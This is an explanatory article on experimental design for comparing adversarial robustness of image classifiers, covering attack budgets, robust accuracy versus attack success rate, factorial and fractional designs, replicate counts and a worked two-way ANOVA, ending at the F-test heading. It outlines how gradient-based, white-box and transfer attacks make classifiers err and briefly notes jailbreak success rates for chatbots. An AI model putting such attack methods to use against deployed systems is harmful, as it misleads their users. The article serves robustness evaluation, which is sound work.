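# Comparing adversarial robustness across models, datasets and architectures: factorial experiments, ANOVA and Tukey's test

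## The terms of a robustness experiment

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when somebody alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, programs that assign a picture a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". A change too slight for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier return the wrong label, but some classifiers withstand such changes much better than others. Researchers run robustness experiments to find out why. They test whether one kind of network holds up better than another, and whether the result stays the same on other images or under another attack. The terms used in these experiments come from computer security and from statistics developed for farm trials.

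### Attacks and their limits

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. The usual attack starts from an ordinary image, works out how the model's error would change if each pixel were slightly brighter or darker, shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the error, and repeats. Two research groups found this method independently in 2013, according to a guide to attacks on machine learning by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025).

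The formal definition is short. A classifier f gives every possible label k a score, and its answer is the label with the highest score. If x is an image with the true label y, then an altered image x′ is an adversarial example when

argmaxₖ fₖ(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

*SDM* (2026), a paper on attack methods, uses this form. The left half requires a wrong answer, and the right half limits the size of the change to ε, the perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attack may make under a stated measure of size. The two common measures are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A budget of 8/255 under ℓ∞ lets an attack change every pixel value at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

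Budgets also vary by dataset. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that uses a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. Comparing scores across the two lists therefore means comparing different budgets as well as different datasets.

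The budget is one part of a threat model, the set of assumptions about the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide these assumptions into goals, capabilities (which include the budget) and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Without a threat model, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits can replace the picture.

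Experiments differ most in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered image on a source model and then tries it on a different model, the target. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) sets out a strict version in which the attacker has full access to the source, has no access to the target, and doesn't adjust the attack to suit the target. The source and target form a model pair, and either can affect the result. Other attacks send queries to the target and learn from its answers. Papers often call both these and transfer attacks "black-box".

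*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) points out that white-box attacks are unrealistic against most systems in use because owners keep the parameters secret. Researchers still run them to test the worst case. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

The choice between white-box and black-box attacks can alter a comparison between architectures. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical imaging models, compares convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, with vision transformers, which cut it into patches and relate every patch to the others. White-box attacks succeeded on 93 to 94% of inputs against the convolutional networks and 99.5 to 100% against the transformers. Black-box attacks succeeded on 75.5 to 79% and 91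 to 93%, respectively. The transformers did worse in both cases, but the gap was about 6 points for white-box attacks and at least 12 for black-box attacks. These figures need some care because they hardly changed as the budget grew sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* interprets this as a sign that success and budget are separate matters. It could also mean that the smallest budget was already large enough, or that the attacks did not make use of the larger budgets.

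### Three ways to score a model

A response is the quantity that an experiment is designed to measure and explain. One such response is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Clean accuracy is the same share with no attack. Ideally, "robust" would mean correct under every change within the budget, but nobody can check every change for networks of realistic size. Researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on the ideal measure, because a better attack might have caused more errors. AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, gives a tighter bound by running four attacks in turn, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones.

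Even the choice of code library can affect measured robustness. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attacks by how close they come to the best known result over a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10, the APGD attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Testing with the second library's version would overstate the robust accuracy of almost any model.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of eligible inputs on which an attack reaches its goal. Papers differ on which inputs are eligible. Some count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, while others count all images. The formula in Cinà and colleagues, for example, divides by the size of the whole dataset.

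| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 900 | 700 |
| Correct after the attack | 540 | 490 |
| Robust accuracy | 54% | 49% |
| ASR among images correct before | 40% | 30% |
| ASR among all images | 46% | 51% |

Model 1 has the higher robust accuracy, but it also has the higher ASR if the ASR covers only the images that each model classified correctly before the attack. The two results measure different things, and readers can't tell which one a paper measured if it reports an ASR without its denominator.

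The same ambiguity is worse for chatbots, where an attack is a prompt meant to draw out a harmful reply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that "attack success rate" (ASR) may refer to a single attempt or to the best of many, and that it depends on who or what judges success. They propose treating each ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, and checking whether two studies estimate the same quantity before comparing their numbers.

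A third response has no fixed budget. An attack searches for the smallest successful perturbation of each image, and the experimenter reports the mean or median size. A larger value means a more robust model. The attack can again only overstate robustness, because it may miss a smaller perturbation that would succeed. The sizes also give a curve of robust accuracy against budget. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the fraction of images whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε, with size zero assigned to images the model misclassifies before any perturbation. Some studies summarise the curve by the normalised area under it.

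### What "the model" refers to

Papers use "the model" for at least four things, and a claim about one of them may not hold for the others.

A network's architecture is the kinds of layers it has, how many there are, and how they connect. The training method is everything used to turn that architecture into a working classifier, including the data, the settings and any defence. A common defence is adversarial training, which makes adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels. The trained weights are the numbers that one training run produces. Training the same architecture by the same method from a different random start produces different weights and usually a slightly different robust accuracy. The deployed system is the weights plus whatever surrounds them in use, such as image resizing, filters and limits on queries. For a chatbot, it includes the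 hidden instructions and the "temperature" setting, which controls how random the replies are. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore include a system's configuration in their definition of an attack's target.

The top three CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench in 2021 show how easily these get mixed up. The first and second, at 66.58% and 65.88% robust accuracy, both used the WideResNet-70-16 architecture but came from different training papers. The third, at 64.64%, came from the same paper as the first but used a different architecture and lacked the extra training data that the first two used. The two-point gap between first and third therefore can't be attributed to either difference alone. Each entry was also a single set of weights, so the list doesn't show how much its accuracy might change if the model were trained again.

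### The parts of an experiment

A factor is a condition that the experimenter deliberately varies, such as architecture, and its levels are the values it takes, such as "convolutional network" and "vision transformer". A cell is one combination of levels, such as vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. A factorial experiment tests combinations of the levels of two or more factors, and a full factorial experiment tests every combination.

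The experimental unit is the thing to which a condition is independently applied. If the condition is an architecture, the unit is a training run, because each run receives one architecture. A replicate is an additional independent unit in the same cell, here another training run. Testing one network on ten thousand images measures that network very precisely but gives no information about how the next run would turn out, so the images are not replicates.

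Testing a single training run on thousands of images can mislead, because a lucky run can improve the results on many images at once. Farm trials had the same problem. In 1852 the Rothamsted agricultural station in England laid out a barley field with each nitrogen treatment in its own strip. All four plots with rape cake, a fertiliser, did better than all four plots with no nitrogen. Yates (1935) observed in *Complex Experiments* that this could equally have happened because one end of the field was more fertile, since the four plots lay side by side.

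Two factors are crossed when every level of one occurs with every level of the other. Architecture and dataset are crossed if each architecture is trained on each dataset. A factor is nested when each of its levels exists only within one level of another factor. Training runs are nested within cells because the third convolutional run doesn't correspond to any particular transformer run, even one started from the same random seed. Test images are nested within datasets, but they are crossed with the models trained on that dataset if all those models are tested on the same images.

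Whether an effect is fixed or random depends on what the experimenter wants to conclude. Architecture has fixed effects if the question concerns only these two architectures. Training runs have random effects because the experimenter uses them as a sample of all the runs that might have taken place. Test images are usually treated as random too, as are image pairs in attacks that make one image imitate another.

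### A main effect and an interaction

Suppose an experimenter trains two architectures several times on each of two datasets and attacks every network in the same way at the same budget. The table gives invented mean robust accuracies in per cent.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 52 | 30 | 41 |
| Vision transformer | 46 | 40 | 43 |
| Mean | 49 | 35 | 42 |

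A simple effect is the effect of one factor at a single level of another. Moving from the convolutional network to the transformer costs 6 points on dataset A and gains 10 on dataset B. The main effect is the average of the two, (−6 + 10)/2 = +2 points. The interaction is the difference between them, 10 − (−6) = 16 points. (Yates halves this figure, so that main effect plus or minus interaction gives back the simple effects: 2 + 8 = 10 and 2 − 8 = −6.)

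"Transformers are 2 points more robust" correctly summarizes the last column but describes neither dataset well. The finding is that the better architecture depends on the dataset, provided the 16 points exceed what repeated runs would produce by chance. Replicates and the F test can check this.

An interaction need not reverse a ranking. In a pea trial that Yates reports, nitrogen raised the total yield of six plots by 47.8 without potash and by 19.6 with it, so it helped in both cases. The interaction in the medical imaging figures is also of this milder kind.

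### Where the design came from

Ronald Fisher, a statistician who joined Rothamsted in 1919, gave factorial experiments their modern form. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, traces the first published analysis-of-variance table to a 1923 paper by Fisher and Mackenzie on potato varieties and manure. In 1926 Rothamsted's director, John Russell, advised experimenters to investigate only one question at a time. Fisher replied the same year, in *The arrangement of field experiments*, that this view was "wholly mistaken" and that large, complex experiments were far more efficient. Speed notes that Fisher could not then point to a single experiment that had succeeded on these principles, but within ten years agricultural researchers in many countries had adopted them. Yates's 1935 paper used Fisher's name for the method, "factorial design", and argued that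 if one team tests fertilisers on a single variety of a crop while another team separately looks for the best variety, the fertiliser results may apply to a variety that nobody will grow.

The invented table shows how the one-question rule fails. An experimenter who follows it starts with the convolutional network on dataset A, at 52%. Changing only the architecture to a transformer gives 46%, a loss of 6 points. Changing only the dataset to B gives 30%, a loss of 22 points. The experimenter would then expect a transformer on dataset B to score 52 − 6 − 22 = 24%, but the true figure is 40%. The 16-point difference is the interaction, and no number of repeats of the first three measurements would reveal it.

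Including the fourth cell need not require more training runs. With three runs in each cell, a factorial experiment uses 12 runs, and each main effect compares six runs with six. Changing one factor at a time takes 18 runs for comparisons of the same size: six at the starting point, six with the new architecture and six with the new dataset. Yates cautioned that this saving is real only when the factors do not interact. When they do, the experimenter must use simple effects, each estimated from half as many runs.

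## Choosing factors, levels and replicates

A robustness experiment needs a question that specifies the response, the factors and their levels. An example is "At a budget of 8/255, does the gap in robust accuracy between these two architectures change between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100?" Here the response is robust accuracy, and the factors are architecture and dataset, each with two levels. "Are transformers more robust?" is too vague because it leaves out the comparison models, the datasets and the attack budget. The example question is about an interaction, which usually takes more training runs to detect than a main effect.

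### A response for models with different clean accuracy

Robust accuracy at one budget is the simplest response, but it is hard to compare across datasets. A model that classifies 60% of unaltered images correctly can't have a robust accuracy above 60%, so the score partly measures how hard the dataset is. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) proposed a response that corrects for accuracy on unaltered images. Using it, they found that networks trained on handwritten digits resist attack better than networks trained on photographs of objects.

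Let f(ε) be a model's accuracy under attack at budget ε, and take an interval of budgets from ε₀ to ε₁. The area under the curve, ∫f(ε)dε, is large if accuracy falls slowly. Dividing the area by the width of the interval, ε₁ − ε₀, gives the average accuracy over the interval. Dividing again by the starting accuracy f(ε₀) gives the average share of that accuracy which the model keeps:

R = (1 / (f(ε₀)(ε₁ − ε₀))) × ∫ f(ε) dε, integrated from ε₀ to ε₁.

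R equals 1 if the attack has no effect and approaches 0 if accuracy collapses at once. In practice the experimenter measures f at a few budgets, joins the points with straight lines and adds up the areas of the strips (the trapezoid rule). Here are two invented models:

| Budget | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Area | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.075 + 0.045 = 0.12 | 0.12 / (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.667 |
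| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 | 0.08 / (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.667 |

Both models lose a third of their original accuracy at each step, so R is the same for both, even though Model 1 is right more often at every budget. R is the better response for measuring how much damage an attack does, and robust accuracy is better for measuring how often the model will be right.

If ε₀ is zero and the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, f(ε)/f(0) is one minus the attack success rate (ASR) on images the model classified correctly before the attack. R is then one minus the average of that ASR over the budgets.

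The choice of interval can change which model ranks as more robust. Suppose one model keeps 90% of its accuracy at budget 0.1 and 10% at 0.2, while another keeps 70% and 60%. Their R values are 0.95 and 0.85 over the interval from 0 to 0.1, but 0.725 and 0.75 over the interval from 0 to 0.2. Kunhardt and colleagues used the interval from 0 to 0.3 for every model. They warn against setting ε₁ too high, because pixels then reach their darkest or brightest values and accuracy drifts towards chance. Some of their curves rose again at large budgets.

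Kunhardt and colleagues' main caveat is that chance levels differ between datasets with different numbers of classes. Guessing is right half the time with two classes and a tenth of the time with ten. If a model starts at 90% accuracy and a perturbation removes all the information it could use, it keeps 50/90 = 56% of its accuracy on a two-class dataset and 10/90 = 11% on a ten-class one. Judged by R, the model therefore looks far more robust on the two-class dataset. Kunhardt and colleagues avoided the problem by using two datasets with ten classes each. For unequal numbers of classes, they suggest a measure such as d′, from signal detection theory, which expresses how well an observer tells classes apart after allowing for guessing. The caveat matters most for weak attacks, because a strong attack searches for a wrong answer and can drive accuracy well below chance, often to zero.

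### Floors and ceilings

Accuracy can't fall below zero, and robust accuracy can't rise above clean accuracy, so differences between models shrink near either limit. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, AutoAttack reduced nearly all the models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. The study used a milder attack instead to keep differences visible, and reports that the two tests agreed for nearly all configurations.

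A floor on scores can create an interaction between architecture and dataset. Suppose that, without a floor, a transformer would score 10 points below a convolutional network on any dataset, and both would score 25 points lower on dataset B than on dataset A. If the transformer reaches the floor on B before losing the full 25 points, the gap between the architectures will be smaller on B than on A.

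| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 30 | 5 |
| Transformer | 20 | 0 (would be −5) |
| Difference | 10 | 5 |

The 5-point interaction in the table is due entirely to the floor. A floor can also hide an interaction. At a large enough budget, accuracy is zero in all four cells, even if a smaller budget would have shown the ranking reverse between datasets. A very small budget can also hide an interaction, because every model stays near its clean accuracy.

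Some interactions depend on the scale even when no cell is near a limit. If one architecture scores 80 and 20 on two datasets and another scores 40 and 10, the gaps are 40 points and 10 points, an interaction of 30. Measured as a ratio, the second architecture scores half as much on both, and there is no interaction. A reversal of the ranking is sturdier, because it survives any increasing transformation applied alike to every cell. (R does not qualify, because it divides each model's curve by a different number.)

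As a precaution, experimenters usually run a pilot over many budgets, then choose budgets at which the scores lie well away from both limits. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) did this for its robust classifiers, which needed larger budgets than ordinary ones, and never pooled the model-specific budgets as common "low" and "high" levels. Budgets chosen separately for each model or dataset cannot be pooled this way, because they are nested within that model or dataset and their levels no longer mean the same thing across the experiment.

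### Which images count

When a study compares several models and computes ASR only on images classified correctly before the attack, the experimenter can test each model on the images that model classified correctly, or test all the models on one shared set of images that they all classified correctly.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, used the rule of separate sets. Their models label a face image as real or manipulated. They computed each ASR over the manipulated images that the target model had caught before the attack, so the ASR excludes mistakes the target makes without an attack. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives a similar reason for using a conditional success rate when attacks are transferred from a source model to a target: a joint rate, which counts how often both models are right before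 the attack and are then both fooled, also depends on the accuracy of both models and on how well the attack worked on the source.

The drawback is that this rule tests each model on images that are easy for it, so a weaker model gets an easier set. In the earlier ASR example, Model 1 classified 900 images correctly before the attack and had an ASR of 40%, while Model 2 classified 700 correctly and had an ASR of 30%. Suppose that Model 1 was also right about all of Model 2's 700 images, and that the attack on Model 1 succeeded on 210 of them. Both models then have an ASR of 30% on those images. Model 1's higher overall ASR comes entirely from its other 200 images, where the attack succeeded 150 times and which Model 2 misclassified without any attack.

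Using one set of images that every model classifies correctly removes that bias and lets the experimenter compare models image by image. *Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, that all fourteen of its models classified correctly. However, such a set contains only images that are easy for every model, and the least accurate model largely determines which images qualify. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) required seven models to be correct, which left 19,025 images, about 38% of the ImageNet validation set. Ozbulak and colleagues call the result a best-case analysis. The remaining images still varied in difficulty, since simple noise or a change of contrast, without any attack,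 changed at least one model's prediction on about half of them.

Adding one poor model shrinks the shared set and changes every model's score. In a factorial experiment with many training runs, the set shrinks with every run, and it can only be defined within a single dataset. A sensible default is to report clean and robust accuracy over all test images, which involves no selection, alongside an ASR computed under a stated rule.

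### Choosing the factors

Six conditions come up in almost every robustness experiment. The table also includes random settings used in many attacks, such as the starting point of the search.

| Candidate factor | Fixed or random | New training runs needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Fixed; random if the claim is about a whole family | Yes |
| Dataset | Fixed; random if the claim is about datasets in general | Yes |
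| Training method | Fixed | Yes |
| Attack | Fixed | No |
| Budget of the attack | Fixed | No |
| Random seed of training | Random | Yes |
| Random seed of the attack | Random | No |

Mamede and colleagues trained three convolutional networks and three transformers. These six networks are fixed levels if the claim concerns only them. If the claim is that transformers in general differ from convolutional networks, the six are samples from two families, and the comparison rests on three units per family, however many times each one is trained. The same distinction applies to datasets. Three datasets are a very small sample and were probably chosen for convenience, so it is usually better to treat them as fixed and limit the claim to those three.

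Attacks and budgets can be added as factors without extra training, because the experimenter can try all of them on the same trained network, but they do not add replicates. The randomness of the attack is often small. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) repeated one attack with three seeds against eleven models, and the standard deviation of the accuracy was at most 1.2 points for any single model and 0.3 for the average. A budget used during adversarial training, however, is part of the training method, so each new value requires new training runs.

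### What to hold fixed

Everything that is not a factor should stay the same or vary at random. This is hard to arrange when architecture is a factor, because different architectures train well under different settings. In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) crossed three architectures with three datasets and trained 50 networks in each cell, 450 in all. The convolutional ResNet-18 trained for 100 to 200 passes over the data with one optimiser, the rule for updating the weights. The other two architectures trained for 300 passes with a different optimiser and heavier alteration of the training images. The "architecture" effect in such a design is the effect of an architecture together with its training settings.

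That can be the right comparison, since a practitioner would train each network with the settings that suit it. Using one recipe for all of them isolates the effect of architecture but may handicap the networks it doesn't suit. The experimenter has to choose one of these comparisons, or make the recipe a factor and cross it with architecture. Kunhardt and colleagues had an easier task because their factor was the dataset. Within each architecture, they kept all training settings the same, matched the digit images to the photographs in size and colour channels, and started the networks for both datasets from the same 20 sets of random weights.

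Changing the dataset also changes the image size, the clean accuracy and the number of classes, which in turn changes the chance level and the number of wrong answers available to an attack. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) found that two attacks needed much smaller perturbations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet. It suggested that class count and input size may both be responsible, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

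Resizing the images of a single dataset can isolate the effect of resolution. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) did this with ImageNet pictures of dogs and churches and found that vulnerability rose with resolution. This seems to contradict the ImageNet result, but how perturbation size is measured may explain part of the difference. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attack on a 32 × 32 colour image can change 3,072 values and reach an ℓ2 size of (8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.7. On a 224 × 224 image, it can change 150,528 values and reach about 12.2, seven times as much. An ℓ2 budget that is large for the smaller image may therefore be modest for the larger one.

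Resolution may also change which model is most robust. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) fixed the ASR at 90% and measured the smallest distortion that achieved it, which avoids choosing a common budget. On one of its three datasets, the most robust model was a MobileNet at resolutions 64 and 128, an EfficientNet at 256 and a classifier built on CLIP at 400. The most effective defence also changed at 400, so the result there can't be attributed to architecture alone.

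Datasets can need different perturbation budgets even when their images look similar. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on FashionMNIST, 16/255 on KMNIST and 24/255 on QMNIST for adversarial training, although all three contain small greyscale images. An experimenter can keep the attacker's limit constant by using one budget for every dataset, or keep the difficulty roughly constant by adjusting the budget to each dataset, but cannot do both. The dataset factor in a robustness experiment therefore always combines several conditions.

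### Units and cost

The experimental unit for architecture, dataset and training method is the training run. The number of runs is the number of levels of each factor multiplied together, times the number of replicates per cell. Three architectures, three datasets and two training methods make 18 cells, so five seeds per cell require 90 runs. A fourth architecture would add 30 more. Testing each network under four attacks at three perturbation budgets takes 1,080 evaluations but no further training.

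An experiment can have many images or model pairs but few independent units. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They produced 240,000 altered images and tested 3,540 ordered model pairs per attack. The pairs are not independent, since each detector appears in 118 of them, so they treated the detector as the unit. They recalculated every result with one detector left out at a time and used the spread to estimate the uncertainty. They acknowledge that with only one detector per combination, they cannot measure how much the results would vary with retraining.

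*How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) tested language models on medical slides and reused the same slides across settings. This violates ANOVA's assumption of independence, so the paper used ANOVA to rank the factors by how much variation they explained, not to test significance.

### Running half of the cells

In a fractional factorial design, the experimenter runs only a chosen subset of the cells. With four two-level factors A, B, C and D, a full design has 2⁴ = 16 cells, and a half fraction has eight. If the levels of each factor are written as − and +, the experimenter runs all eight combinations of A, B and C, and sets D in each run to the product of their signs, D = ABC.

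| Run | A | B | C | D = ABC | AB | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | − | + | − | − |
| 3 | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | + | + |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | + | + |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + |

To estimate the interaction of A and B, the experimenter subtracts the mean of the runs with a minus under AB from the mean of those with a plus. The CD column is identical because CD = C × ABC = AB × C², and C² is always +1. The estimate for the interaction of C and D is therefore the same number, and statisticians call the two effects aliases.

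Let A be architecture, B dataset, C training method and D pretraining. The eight runs estimate only the sum of the AB and CD interactions. A contrast of 8 points could mean that the better architecture depends on the dataset, or that adversarial training works better after pretraining. It could also be the sum of a 16-point interaction and a −8-point one. Repeating the same eight runs would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate the two interactions.

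AC and BD are aliases too, as are AD and BC, and each main effect is aliased with a three-factor interaction. The NIST statistics handbook describes two ways to separate aliased effects. The experimenter can run the other eight cells, or add four runs that separate only the interactions involving one chosen factor. The second option, with 12 runs in total, leaves none for estimating random error.

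Half fractions are therefore good for finding the few factors with large main effects among many candidates. They are poorly suited to studying how architecture and dataset interact, because that interaction is aliased. Smaller fractions alias more effects with each other. In a five-factor, eight-run example from Rocke's *Fractional Factorial Designs* (2025), the main effect of D is aliased with the interaction of B and C. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) says its eight-run plan for five factors keeps the main effects unconfounded, but that is true only if there are no two-factor interactions. Keeping five main effects clear of those interactions takes 16 runs.

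Some designs become fractional because money or time runs out. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of language models that look up documents, completed 167 runs of a larger factorial plan. These runs were still enough to estimate all 28 two-way interactions, but group sizes ranged from one to seven, so some estimates were much less precise than others.

### How many runs per group

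The number of replicates depends on how much runs vary and on the smallest difference worth finding. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For two groups of n runs each, with standard deviation σ between runs and a true difference Δ, the normal approximation is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. With σ = 2 points and Δ = 3 points, n = 2 × 7.84 × 4/9 ≈ 7 runs per group. This assumes that σ is known. If σ is estimated from the same runs, the test uses the t distribution, and seven runs per group give about 73% power while eight give about 80%. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, made this kind of calculation familiar in reinforcement learning, where results vary widely between runs.

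Estimating σ is the hard part. For clean accuracy, Huang measured standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.69 points across the nine cells. Robust accuracy after adversarial training seems to vary by a similar amount. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports standard deviations of 0.37 to 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, and *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports 0.2 to 0.7 under a different kind of attack. Both papers used three runs per method, which is very few for estimating a spread. If run scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 0.5 from three runs is compatible with a true value from 0.26 to 3.1.

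Other measures of robustness can vary far more. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits with different seeds. They measured certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.057 points for clean accuracy and 28.9 points for certified robustness. With the latter standard deviation, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 1,460 runs per group. The standard deviation of certified robustness also depended on the budget, and was 22.3 points at 0.006, 28.9 at 0.007 and 20.5 at 0.008. It was largest where the average network passed on about half the inputs, which is where a small shift in the curve of robustness against budget changes the score most. The spread in clean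 accuracy therefore can't be used to choose the number of runs for a robustness experiment, and a σ measured at one budget may be wrong for another.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running a pilot of about ten seeds and deciding in advance what the smallest improvement that matters is. This advice is for paired comparisons, where the relevant spread is the spread of the differences within pairs. Pairing reduces the number of runs needed only if the paired scores are positively correlated, and the pilot data can show whether they are.

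### Runs for an interaction

Interaction estimates are noisier than main-effect estimates. In a balanced two-by-two design with N runs in total, a main effect is the difference between two means of N/2 runs each, so its variance is σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so it involves four means of N/4 runs each. Its variance is 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N, which is four times that of a main effect, and its standard error is twice as large.

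Andrew Gelman shows in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that an interaction half as large as the main effect needs 16 times as many runs for the same power. Its standard error is twice the main effect's, so it is a quarter as large relative to its standard error, and making up that difference takes 4² = 16 times as many runs. An experiment with 80% power for the main effect has about 10% power for such an interaction. When the interaction reaches significance, its estimate is on average more than three times too large.

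MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* disputes the general lesson that interactions are harder to detect than main effects. In its simulations of two-by-two experiments, the two have equal power. The disagreement is about what counts as an equal effect. The simulations use a scale like Yates's, which halves the difference between the simple effects, and on that scale both estimates have the same standard error. Gelman's arithmetic gives the same result, since power is equal when the unhalved interaction is twice the main effect. Which is easier to detect therefore depends on how large the interaction really is. In the earlier invented table, the main effect was 2 points and the interaction 16. With σ = 2 and three runs per cell, their standard errors would be 1.15 and 2.31, and the interaction would be much easier to detect.

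The same formulas give the effect sizes the 90-run design can detect. The table assumes σ = 2 points, 80% power and no correction for multiple comparisons.

| Comparison of two architectures | Runs compared | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged over datasets and training methods | 30 and 30 | 1.4 points |
| On one dataset, averaged over training methods | 10 and 10 | 2.5 points |
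| On one dataset with one training method | 5 and 5 | 3.5 points |
| Change in the gap between two datasets | four groups of 10 | 3.5 points |

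## Analysis of variance, worked through on one experiment

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) divides the variation in a set of scores among the factors, their interactions and error, which is the variation between runs in the same cell. The calculation needs only averages and squares, so a small invented experiment can show all of it.

Suppose an experimenter trains three architectures, A, B and C, on each of two datasets, with four runs per cell, and measures every network's robust accuracy at the same budget. To keep the arithmetic simple, the four accuracies in each cell are 3 and 1 points below the cell's mean and 1 and 3 points above it. The cell means, in per cent, are as follows.

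| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| B | 54 | 42 | 48 |
| C | 58 | 38 | 48 |
| Mean | 54 | 40 | 47 |

### The two-way model

The model behind a two-way ANOVA writes each score as a sum of five parts:

Yᵢⱼₖ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

Here Yᵢⱼₖ is the score of run k of architecture i on dataset j. The grand mean is μ, the effect of architecture i is αᵢ, the effect of dataset j is βⱼ, their interaction is γᵢⱼ, and the error of that run is εᵢⱼₖ.

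The model has more unknowns than the cell means can determine. For example, adding 5 to μ and subtracting 5 from every αᵢ would leave all the scores unchanged. In *Efficient Tests for Testing in Two-Way ANOVA Under Heteroscedasticity*, Mondal and Kumar (2026) use the standard remedy of requiring that the α's sum to zero, the β's sum to zero, and the γ's sum to zero along every row and every column.

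The estimates are then simple. An architecture's effect is its mean minus the grand mean, so A has 45 − 47 = −2. A dataset's effect works the same way. The interaction in a cell is what remains of the cell mean after removing the other parts:

γᵢⱼ = cell mean − architecture mean − dataset mean + grand mean

For C on dataset 1 this is 58 − 48 − 54 + 47 = +3. The full set is:

| | γ on dataset 1 | γ on dataset 2 | α |
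|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| B | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| C | +3 | −3 | +1 |
| β | +7 | −7 | |

The best run of C on dataset 2 scored 41, which the model splits into 47 + 1 − 7 − 3 + 3. If every γ were zero, the gap between any two architectures would be the same on both datasets.

### Sums of squares

A sum of squares measures how much of the variation belongs to one part of the model. The experimenter squares the part's value for every run and adds up the results. Each architecture has 8 runs, each dataset 12 and each cell 4, so:

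- Architecture: 8 × [(−2)² + 1² + 1²] = 48
- Dataset: 12 × [7² + (−7)²] = 1,176
- Interaction: 4 × [(−2)² + 2² + (−1)² + 1² + 3² + (−3)²] = 112
- Error: 6 × [(−3)² + (−1)² + 1² + 3²] = 120

These sums of squares add up to 1,456, the same total as subtracting 47 from each of the 24 scores, squaring the differences and adding them. They add up exactly because every cell has the same number of runs. In most tables with unequal numbers of runs per cell, some of the variation could be attributed to more than one effect.

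### The F test

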